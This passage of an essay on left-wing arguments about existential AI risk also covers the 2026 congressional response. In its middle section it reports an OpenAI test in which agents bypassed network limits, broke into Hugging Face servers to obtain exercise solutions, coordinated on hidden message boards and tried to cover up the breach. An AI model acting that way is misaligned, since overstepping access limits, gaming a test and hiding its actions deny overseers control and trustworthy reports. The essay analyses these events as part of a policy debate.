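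Stopping would avoid the bottom row of the table and the worst of the upper right, but it would also rule out the upper left, where machines do the work and everyone benefits. Many socialists have hoped for that world since Marx. Anyone willing to give it up has to think either that it is very unlikely or that the other three outcomes would do far more harm than it would do good. Lovely seems to think both. But he does not want to give up AI altogether. He calls the underlying technique "incredible" and says the wrong people are pointing it at the wrong things.

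A ban on superintelligence alone would leave the problems of job loss and inequality mostly untouched, since AI well short of superintelligence could still replace millions of people and enrich a few. Progressives who fear both extinction and these economic harms would need labor protections as well as the ban, however closely the causes are related.

The upper left may also be hard to keep. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half when oil revenue collapsed. Two years later, furious Alaskans elected a successor who had promised to restore it. They could still vote, and the state still needed them to teach, fix roads and fight fires. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what would happen to a dividend like that if the state no longer needed people.

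## The objection from the left that existential risk is billionaire ideology

*Gradual Disempowerment* and most of Lovely's work assume that AI could soon do nearly everything people do. Many left-wing writers reject that assumption because they think AI is much weaker than its makers claim. They also think that anyone who warns of extinction is repeating a story very rich men tell about their own products.

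Jacobin published several views on existential AI risk in September 2026, soon after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, attacked the warnings on September 16 in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which the website Africa Is a Country reprinted as *The extinction pitch* (2026). Phillips took the other side the next day. A week later, Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that the debate was largely beside the point.

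The skeptics say that language models only predict words, that software has no goals of its own, that the warnings are advertising, that the idea comes from a strange futurist creed, and that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

### Predicting the next word

In 2021 Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues wrote a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that the models string words together by probability without understanding them. Other researchers have cited the paper about 8,000 times.

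Bender argues on philosophical grounds that no amount of text could teach a model meaning, because text contains only the form of language, while meaning connects words to things in the world. In one of her thought experiments, someone who knows no Thai sits in a library of Thai books without pictures or translations. That person might learn which words tend to follow which, but could never find out which one means "elephant".

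Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), calling AI a con that exists to make somebody money. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow has called AI "spicy autocomplete". In *The left is missing out on AI* (Transformer, February 2026), Dan Kagan-Kans found much the same view in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1. If this view is right, extinction is not worth discussing, because autocomplete is not going to seize power.

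Kagan-Kans replies that predicting the next word can be very hard. If a sum such as 347 × 86 appears nowhere in a model's training text, the model has to do something equivalent to multiplying to continue it reliably with 29,842. Models still produce text piece by piece, but companies no longer train them only to imitate the internet. Once a model has learned from text, they reward it for answers that people prefer, and they train newer models to work through problems step by step. He compares the "just" in "just autocomplete" to an old argument about the climate. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter until one learns how it absorbs heat.

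Events have contradicted the skeptics on AI progress. In the fall of 2025 n+1 predicted that AI's improvement, "already slowing", would stall, but within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released much stronger models. By late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that had stumped specialists for decades. Software had checked the proofs line by line, which shows they are correct whether or not the AI understood them.

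Language models also do more than write. Seymour objects that a language model can't "hack" anything because it can only continue a sequence of text, and he is right about a model on its own. But companies connect models to a program called a harness, which runs the model's text as commands and gives the model the results as more text. If the model predicts a command that opens a locked server, the harness runs the command and the server opens.

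Bender's own claim concerns meaning, so no test could refute it and no one can use it to predict what models will be unable to do. Kagan-Kans thinks most people who repeat the claim secondhand don't realize this and believe they are describing the machines' limits. Bender's warning about fluency has held up better. Models still make things up, and a confident answer isn't proof that its facts are right.

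Kagan-Kans also finds it odd that the left accuses bosses of replacing workers with something that can't do the work. Doctorow's position is more coherent. In a December 2025 speech that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, he said that AI companies promise investors a machine that can do your job, so that your boss can fire you, keep half your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. A boss who believes the promise can fire people even if it's false. The LPE Project, a left-leaning network of legal scholars, reports in *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* that some companies that claimed to have replaced workers with AI later quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. But Doctorow's argument requires AI to be bad at the work, so it gets weaker with each model that does the work well.

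Some of the left's reasons for disbelief are good ones. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry had spent the previous decade or so on cryptocurrencies that appear to be useless. According to Spectre's essay, some people dismiss AI because they are tired of hearing about it. The left also listens mostly to universities, which kept more of the doubters. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI at Cambridge University, says that researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave for companies, partly because only companies could afford enough computers.

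None of this makes extinction likely. Kagan-Kans's comparison with the climate is fair to people who deny that AI can do much, but not to people who doubt that it will kill everyone, because scientists have measured global warming and nobody has measured the chance of extinction. Bengio's panel named three conditions for loss of control, and greater ability satisfies only one of them. Calculators have beaten everyone at arithmetic for half a century without harming anyone. A machine that proves theorems could be just as harmless, and a better model may be safer in some respects because it is less likely to misunderstand a request. To argue that a very capable machine is dangerous, a person also has to show that it might use its abilities against people's wishes. Seymour thinks it makes no sense to say that of software.

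### Whether software can have goals

Seymour traces the reasoning that Häggström laid out, in which almost any goal leads a machine to seek survival and resources, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Seymour objects to the word "goal". A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, and people may say that it "wants" to, but the purpose belongs to whoever built and set it. He thinks the same is true of a language model, which he describes as a fixed function that runs when someone uses it, with no inner life and no existence between uses. Researchers may predict its behavior well by treating it as though it had goals, which philosophers call taking the "intentional stance". But in Seymour's view such a goal is only a label for what the model regularly does, and a label cannot cause anything, including further goals such as survival. He says that people who warn of extinction start by using the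 label and end up treating it as a real cause, without admitting the change.

The argument that AI has no mind is the most careful one the skeptics make, and it is a good reason to distrust headlines about what an AI "wanted". But the theory of existential risk doesn't require AI to have a mind. A guided missile has no inner life, and it still turns when the plane turns. A thermostat is harmless because it can only switch the heating on and off. The fear is about a system that looks for another route when the obvious one is blocked, which would be just as dangerous to the people in its way whether or not it felt anything.

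Both sides use the summer's breakout at OpenAI as evidence. The company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had relaxed the restrictions that normally make them refuse such work. The models inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had the solutions on one of its servers. They got around the limits on their internet access and broke in. "Nothing went rogue," Seymour writes, because the models did what OpenAI had instructed them to. He quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who says such systems exist to do this kind of thing. Phillips says the models defied explicit directions not to use the web.

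The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI gave the models a task and a limit, and they broke the limit to finish the task. Much of the worry about loss of control concerns this kind of behavior, in which a machine pursues an assigned task by means nobody would have allowed. The machine doesn't have to rebel against its makers, and neither these models nor the boat in Coast Runners did.

Seymour's description of the hack also counts against his claim that the goals people ascribe to a model cannot generate new ones. Nobody told the models to enter Hugging Face. The exercise was to find solutions, the server was a way to get them, and getting past the network limits was a way to reach the server. The theory requires only this kind of step, in which one aim leads a system to another that nobody gave it.

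The agents also found a way around not existing between uses. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, describes a 91-page report on the incident by METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate. About 1,200 agents built secret message boards, planned the hack there and then tried to cover it up, leaving tens of thousands of messages behind. They worked much like a person who forgets everything overnight but can still carry out a long plan by reading yesterday's notes.

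The case has limits as evidence. OpenAI had deliberately loosened the models' restrictions, the agents were seeking test answers rather than their own survival, and Futrelle says they showed no superhuman intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's researchers, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but nobody knows how to measure that distance. Her reason for worrying is more convincing than her estimate. Later swarms might hide their tracks more skillfully, and companies might keep quiet, so the next warning might be less clear.

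Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, objects to making AI the subject of the sentence "AI could kill us all." In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026), he grants that AI systems have committed felony hacks and generated kill lists, but says they did so because people programmed and directed them to. He would rather worry about the people and the corporations. He is right about who is to blame, but OpenAI can be fully responsible for a hack that it did not plan, and establishing its guilt doesn't help anyone stop the system that carried out the hack.

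### The marketing argument

Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, although a week earlier he had written on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game". He argues that their warnings still serve as a sales pitch. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

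The pitch is that a technology that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, and that investors and governments will pay a great deal for that power. It also holds that someone is bound to build the technology, so it had better be the people who worry about it. The warning becomes a reason to give money to the company that issues it. Seymour adds that talk of apocalypse hasn't hurt Anthropic, whose valuation he puts at $965 billion. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) had already presented hype as a structural part of an economy that runs on venture capital, rather than a crazy by-product. Marx thinks Sanders has fallen for the pitch and is basing policy on it.

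In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist. As Newport says, nobody would put up with that from Ford. But nobody would dismiss the report as an advertisement and keep driving the truck, either. The government would inspect the trucks. The natural response is the title of a Current Affairs article, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*.

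Other skeptics attack the insiders' authority. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, makes the fair complaint that journalists repeat round numbers such as 10 or 20 percent and seldom ask for evidence.

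If the marketing argument is right, executives should talk more about extinction as they have more to sell. Lovely told Current Affairs that Sam Altman did the reverse. Before founding OpenAI, Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. As he came closer to power and profit, he spoke much less about the danger, and in a short essay on AI's future he named only one risk, large-scale unemployment. Lovely accepts that companies have sometimes used talk of extinction to promote their products or put off regulation. Meta's record also counts against the argument. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for years, ridiculed the idea of extinction, and Meta's share price still rose several times over between the start of 2023 and 2025. Companies can evidently sell AI without warning of extinction, though such warnings might still help some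 of them.

Phillips concedes to the skeptics that Silicon Valley oversold crypto and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of catastrophe, from overpopulation to microscopic black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, did not come true. He also includes the Y2K computer bug, a poor example because programmers spent years fixing it. But he points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, there is a wolf. False alarms are a reason to distrust the people who raised them, but they aren't evidence about whether the danger is real.

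A motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false. A roofer who says your roof leaks wants the job, but the roof may still leak. How much a warning should count depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Someone who starts with, say, a 5 percent belief that AI could cause extinction should adjust that belief accordingly.

| Who gives the warning (invented figures) | Chance of the warning if the danger is real | Chance of the warning if it isn't | Listener's belief afterward |
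|---|---|---|---|
| A seller who would warn either way | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| An outsider with nothing to gain | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| An executive who would probably stop building if the danger were real | 45% | 90% | 3% |

If the warnings are pure marketing, the top row applies and the listener has learned nothing. The belief should stay at 5 percent, not fall to zero, where many skeptics take it. A warning counts as evidence against the danger only if the bottom row is right, which is close to what Lazar and his colleagues argued in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that newcomers to the subject reason the same way and conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere. But Seymour himself explains why a sincere executive might keep building. Those who see themselves as conscientious think they have to develop AI before worse people do. Someone who thinks like that will keep warning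 and keep building, even if the reasoning is foolish.

Phillips relies on the middle row. He names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the British government's AI Security Institute, and neither of them sells AI. He also mentions dozens of researchers with no money at stake. But Bailey was warning about the banking system. The institute has turned from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, which is closer to a warning about extinction but doesn't predict it. These examples support the claim Phillips mostly makes, that AI could be far more dangerous than the critics of hype admit. He says people can accept this without finding extinction especially plausible.

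People without a financial motive may also have influenced one another. If a hundred researchers took the idea from the same few books and circle of friends, their agreement is little more evidence than one researcher's opinion. Some of the left's most serious critics of AI think this is what happened.

### TESCREAL

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper that gave the suspected source a name, TESCREAL. It is an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

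- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind.
- **Extropianism** was a mostly Californian version of it from the late 1980s and 1990s, whose followers hoped for endless growth and very long lives.
- **Singularitarianism** expects machines to improve themselves so quickly that they transform the world, and wants to bring this about safely.
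- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space.
- **Rationalism** here means an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries to reason better, especially about AI.
- **Effective altruism** is the charitable movement that gave AI safety much of its support.
- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to the far future because so many people might live in it.

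Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of a superhuman future that descends from eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. In their view, people who want superintelligence and people who fear it belong to the same movement. Both groups consider its arrival the most important event in history and neglect the people whom AI companies exploit now. Gebru and Torres would prefer that engineers build testable systems with a limited, well-defined purpose.

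Yudkowsky's life fits the description well. He now predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone, but Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky skipped high school and college to try to create it, hoping it would colonize the galaxy. Seymour calls the fear the "dark obverse" of the singularity that technology executives celebrate. Hong (2026) similarly complains in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future* that a narrow group of tech elites promotes both optimistic and pessimistic hype, and that both kinds assume technology moves in an unstoppable straight line.

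Much of this is accurate as a history of how the idea reached Silicon Valley. It explains why so many of the people who talk about extinction know each other, and why Altman and Musk were ready to listen. But that history doesn't show that the idea is wrong. Johannes Kepler was right that the planets move in ellipses, even though he cast horoscopes and wanted the planets to express a divine harmony.

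The idea is also older than most of these movements. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't easily interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, to warn him that automatic factories would put the union's members out of work, and offered to help. Wiener had both of the fears that Sanders has now, long before there was an AI industry.

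People today don't need a futurist creed to take existential risk from AI seriously either. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, published in the communist magazine Cosmonaut, Villarreal (2026) writes that he thinks there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take the companies at their word. But he also thinks that the present technology is on track for human-level AI, "with all the associated risks", and that skepticism has warped the judgment of otherwise hardheaded people on the left. He is interested in how this will affect class struggle.

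The futurist background matters more for priorities. Bostrom once estimated that the Earth alone could support at least ten million billion future human lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average, and almost any present harm looks small beside that. People on the left are right to be alarmed by arithmetic that can justify neglecting nearly everyone alive.

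But progressives who worry about existential risk can reject that calculation and keep their conclusion. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1 percent chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million deaths on average. That figure still depends on the 1 percent, and people close to these movements have produced many of the best-known estimates of the risk. Grace and her colleagues surveyed a much broader group, but its answers were also guesses.

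### Robinson's question about the mechanism

Nathan Robinson, who edits Current Affairs, wrote after Coxon's resignation that he was still confused about how AI would kill literally everyone. "What's the mechanism?" he asked, wondering whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory and make a deadly virus. Jones complains that Coxon gave little detail, and says there is no evidence for recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger fears. If Jones means a loop that runs without people, he seems to be right. But companies already use AI to speed up their own research, so the process has at least begun, with people still directing it.

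Robinson himself had described part of a mechanism in his Current Affairs interview with Lovely. He said that one thing protecting humanity from catastrophe is how hard it would be for a psychopath to make a pandemic virus in a garage, and he worried that this would change if everyone had the equivalent of a thousand scientists on a computer. In that scenario, a human intends the deaths. Seymour, while mocking the idea, lists the usual steps for a machine that acts on its own. It copies itself to other computers, takes over bioweapons laboratories or military systems, and hires people with money it has obtained. The proposed mechanism has therefore been described, and the dispute is about whether each step could work and whether a machine would take it.

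Skeptics most doubt the claim that AI would kill everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans, and the rest survived. To kill everyone, a virus would have to reach remote islands, submarines and Antarctic research stations. An AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who run power plants and make chips, and would soon stop working unless robots could do those jobs, which they can't in 2026. The AI might wait until they could, or have a goal that doesn't depend on its own survival, but both possibilities complicate the scenario and make it less believable within a decade.

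When asked how AI would cause extinction, people who fear it often compare the situation to chess. An amateur playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which move will do it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that not being able to name the method settles the matter. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster with only a king would lose to a careful beginner with a full set. Intelligence helps much less without resources to use it on, and AI's resources will depend on how much of the economy and the armed forces people hand over to it.

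It is also unwise to dismiss a danger because nobody has explained how it would happen. Manufacturers began putting CFCs in refrigerators around 1930, partly because the gases seemed safe, and nobody described how they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Many other inventions had no known way of causing a global disaster and never caused one, so ignorance alone can't justify a ban, but it can justify studying the question. Robinson's version is much harder to answer than the question of how people could permanently lose control of AI. That requires only that people come to depend on systems they can no longer correct, without any virus or robot laboratory.

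### Mistakes without superintelligence

Marcetic does not dismiss superintelligence, and he thinks people should find out what happened at Hugging Face. He objects that AI already endangers humanity because it is bad at things. He cites CNN's report that AI "almost started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. An analyst at an American special operations command had used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials looked into the report and called off the operation.

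A war between the two countries could go nuclear, so Marcetic has described how AI could lead to a global catastrophe because people trust it too much, even if it has no goals, never escapes and is no more intelligent than we are. Zeng Yi had made the same point to Sanders in April. Marcetic also cites American officers who used Maven, Palantir's military software, to cut the work of choosing targets in Iran from hours to minutes. They assumed that it would catch errors, and an attack killed scores of schoolgirls. Another of his examples is college students who have AI write their essays and leave with weaker memories and less ability to think for themselves.

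He blames exaggeration for part of this, since people who believe AI is brilliant will use it where it isn't ready. That is a more worrying charge against hype than wasted investment. Talk of extinction may contribute, but in CNN's account the causes are young analysts who are used to the technology and a Defense Department in a hurry to adopt it, and both could trust a chatbot without hearing about superintelligence.

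Marcetic also thinks that fixation on a future superintelligence makes people forget present harms. Scientific American had argued the same after the 2023 statement on extinction, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software. Researchers have since tested this distraction argument in experiments. Whatever the results, the two dangers clearly need different laws. In the case of the ship, AI was worse than its users thought, while the 1,200 agents on secret message boards were more capable than their makers were prepared for. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose would not have stopped the analyst unless it had also covered the chatbot. A rule that someone must check AI-written intelligence before the military acts on it might have stopped the analyst, but it would do nothing about the agents.

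Some critics on the left no longer find the word "hype" very useful. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay on the writer Hagen Blix's website, argues that calling something hype is a claim about whether it works, and that getting rid of all the hype would solve hardly any problems. The essay objects to what companies and governments are trying to do with AI. Surveillance is worse when it works, and an employer can do more to workers with good software than with bad. This criticism doesn't depend on the skeptics being right about what AI can do.

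Merchant tells people who ask him that AI will not go rogue and kill them. But he is willing to let that fear help fuel the movement against the big technology companies, because he thinks what they are actually doing is bad enough to justify it. This would bring in new supporters, though some of them would want a ban on superintelligence and might feel cheated if the movement won its other demands and dropped that one.

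## How colleagues and allies have responded in practice

Few of Sanders's colleagues had sponsored his AI bills when the bills appeared. Sponsoring a bill is harder to take back than agreeing with him about AI in an interview.

### Sponsors

When Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence on September 23, 2026, Roll Call named no other sponsor. The data center moratorium began with more support. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine other Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The printed House bill lists Jim McGovern, Rashida Tlaib, Bonnie Watson Coleman, Adelita Grijalva, Terri Sewell, Jesús García, Dan Goldman, Steve Cohen and André Carson. Members can sign on at any time, so the December totals are probably at least this high.

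The Congressional Progressive Caucus has nearly 100 members. At most nine of the moratorium's ten House sponsors belong to it, since Sewell, a moderate, does not. The ban's two sponsors were the caucus's chair, Casar, and its only senator, Sanders. Casar was not among the moratorium's first sponsors, but that may mean little because members often join a bill weeks after it appears. Ocasio-Cortez was not named on the ban, which fits her view that corruption and speculation are the real dangers.

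In August, Casar led 31 members in asking OpenAI to explain its breakout. Asking for information is much easier than asking for a ban, but poor prospects alone don't explain why the ban had only two sponsors, because progressives also sponsor ambitious bills that can't pass. In 2019, more than 100 House Democrats sponsored Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance for everyone, although the Republican Senate was certain to ignore it. However, its supporters had been recruiting in the House since 2003, while Sanders and Casar introduced their ban 20 days after announcing it and six weeks before the election.

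Fear of the industry's money may also have kept members of Congress from backing the moratorium. The fund Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a politician who had regulated AI, and The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book* reports fears that such spending would make others more reluctant to regulate it. Two of the moratorium's cosponsors, García and Watson Coleman, were leaving Congress anyway, so the industry could not spend against their reelection, but they also won't be there to sponsor the next version. Two people are too few to prove much about the effect of the industry's money.

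Members of Congress who sponsor the moratorium do not necessarily fear human extinction. *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from Terri Sewell's office, attributes her decision to the demands that data centers make on water and other public resources, including in her Alabama district. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, mentions AI's effects on safety, but her own statement begins with the same present harms as her March statement.

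### Colleagues who stayed away

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, one of several Democrats who have explained their opposition to a moratorium, called the idea "idiocy" in March and warned that it would only help China to move faster. Even someone who thought superintelligence could kill everyone might oppose a halt in one country for the same reason, if they expected China to build it instead.

The Democrats on the committees that received the bills matter more than Warner, because a committee's chair can refuse to hold a hearing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, said soon after the moratorium appeared that she was open to the White House's AI framework, as Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that received Ocasio-Cortez's bill, was not one of its original cosponsors. Both are in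 line to lead those committees in January. Democrats could then block bills from Sanders, who caucuses with them.

Some labor leaders have not followed him either. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts federation and others made clear at the AFL-CIO's convention in Minneapolis that they did not support the moratorium. Lynch said hospitals and universities needed data centers, and that companies could build them responsibly. But unions can want the construction work and still distrust the companies, and the convention then passed a resolution telling politicians that they could not stand with both working people and Big Tech's drive for profit.

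### Milder bills

On September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that the guidelines would be voluntary.

The guidelines could help a business that wants to let an agent handle its invoices. They would do less about a breakout during a company's own tests, like OpenAI's in July. Voluntary standards can become binding, though. The same agency published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, and three years later Trump ordered federal departments to use it. A future president could do the same with rules for AI agents, but those rules would not stop a company from developing a more dangerous model.

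Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a kill switch in July, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee handling Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium, has since said he favored one for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. A narrow measure against loss of control appealed to a Republican chairman, while a halt to construction divided Democrats. However, a kill switch works only on computers that its owner controls, and OpenAI's agents had got into another company's computers.

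Hashim and Irwin mention two other bipartisan efforts. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act. Senators John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were reportedly working on a bill but seemed far from a deal in October. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their preferred bill in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. That gave Democrats who wanted strong rules a reason to wait and those who wanted any rules at all a reason to compromise quickly.

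### Possible presidents

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's demand that companies "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced it, only one answered directly, and about half did not reply, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said, then discussed permits for energy projects and who should pay for power lines rather than Sanders's concern about machines escaping control.

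Khanna also avoided the question and talked about data centers. In May, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026), he differed from Sanders most in not backing a moratorium on building them. By August he wanted a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, three of the states most likely to decide a presidential election. He said companies had forced data centers on communities there.

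Two weeks later, Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) records at least 22 politicians who answered his post with calls for regulation within a day, all but three of them Democrats. The group included two governors and seven senators. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, said it was becoming clearer that AI threatened humanity. Two weeks later, Sanders and Casar introduced a ban, which gave the same politicians a chance to do something harder than reply to a post that more than 100 million people had seen.

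The table compares some of the possible candidates' answers about a halt in August with what they did or proposed in September.

| Possible candidate | Asked in August about a halt | In September |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Her office declined to comment | Warned of corruption and a crash in AI stocks |
| Ro Khanna | Did not address it | Asked for a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models |
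| Chris Murphy | Pointed to his essay about Silicon Valley's values | Wanted regulation that lets research continue |
| Pete Buttigieg | Did not reply | Wanted federal rules like those for aviation or nuclear energy |
| Gavin Newsom | Did not reply | Signed two state laws on AI safety and an executive order |

Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, said on television that "of course" he believed AI posed a threat to humanity. Murphy described companies "in a blind race to build a death machine first", which makes his warning the previous November that AI would "destroy us" look more literal. Neither man cited the threat as a reason to stop. Murphy thought regulation could easily solve the problem while research continued. This is their main disagreement with Sanders, who thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. A regulator for superintelligence would lack the decades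 of past accidents that inform the rules for airplanes and reactors.

Khanna's demands were the closest to Sanders's. He wanted an agency like those for nuclear power and airplanes, hearings with researchers such as Coxon, and protection for whistleblowers. But his criminal penalties, like the safety condition in the March moratorium, would apply only when a company released a model.

Ocasio-Cortez's record shows that silence on a proposal is not always refusal. In December 2025 her spokesperson would not say whether she supported a data center moratorium (Axios, *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, 2025). Three months later she announced one with Sanders. Her office has also been silent about halting AI itself, and she could come to support that too, though what she said in September makes it less likely.

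### The midterms

According to Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Democrats looked likely on the morning after the November elections to hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Hashim thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban on superintelligence, though, supporters would need four Republicans to end a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump, who wants the United States to build superintelligence first, would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 29 in the House.

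Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, also expect Democrats to split, because many different kinds of Democrats won and voters will judge them on what they pass. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. Anyone who wants to pass a law while Trump is president has a practical reason to prefer something like the FRONTIER Act to a ban he would veto, whatever they believe about extinction.

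Some progressives will ask why they should negotiate at all when their side did so well. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. Political funds that favor AI safety or oppose the AI industry spent $44.4 million on the midterms, while pro-industry funds spent $27.9 million. Two of the anti-industry funds targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. That record would be less impressive if most of those candidates were Republicans, since Democrats won so widely.

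These results weaken one excuse for staying away from Sanders's bills, since a politician who warned about AI in 2026 could expect help as well as attacks. But the industry has plenty left to spend. Leading the Future got $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. A candidate for president in 2028 has more reason to worry about that money than a House member in a safe seat.

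The midterm results are also better evidence of opinion on data centers than on superintelligence, since a town can vote against a data center because of noise without considering loss of control. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) includes five Democrats among the leading possible candidates, but only Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia sit in Congress and could sponsor the ban when Sanders brings it back in January. Newsom, Buttigieg and Kamala Harris could only endorse it. Sanders says candidates must start talking about a ban now, so their answers in January will be easier to interpret than their answers in August, when many people had not yet heard of one.

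### Company employees and safety groups

Fortune reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, said superintelligence might go extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, thought the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

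These employees' endorsements are better evidence of belief than most of what politicians have done, because the bill would ban the product their employers are trying to build. The endorsements are also hard to explain as marketing. Calling a company's AI dangerous can advertise the company's power, but few companies would want their staff to demand prison terms for making it. Employees also take a real risk by speaking out. OpenAI fired three people in early October, and one of them blamed the firings on their concern for safety, according to Hashim and Irwin.

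Still, the people who endorsed the ban are a small minority of the industry. More than 1,100 employees had signed the July letter, which made the much weaker demand for tools to slow AI development. Some of them may think a permanent ban goes too far, while others may agree with it but work under managers who would not forgive them for saying so.

Safety groups have been more reserved. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the bill. His organization had already signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for a halt to superintelligence. The two positions are compatible because the declaration's halt could be lifted, whereas the bill's ban is permanent.

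Steinhauser also wanted an international agreement first. Three weeks earlier, he had asked Trump and Xi for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement to end the race. Sanders and Casar want such an agreement too, but they would start with a ban at home. Steinhauser's group also hopes to persuade a Republican president, so it has good reason to be careful about endorsing a bill by Bernie Sanders.

Safety advocates have been uneasy since Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill in March. A week later, the newsletter Transformer observed that AI populism was "having a moment", but not in the way that traditional safety advocates might have hoped. Many of them had spent years on tests and standards for frontier models, while the first big progressive bill dealt with data centers, electricity costs and wages. It would have slowed AI without requiring anyone to check whether a model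 was dangerous. To progressives, safety advocates offered rules for machines that did not yet exist and little for towns near data centers.

### Sharing a stage with Steve Bannon

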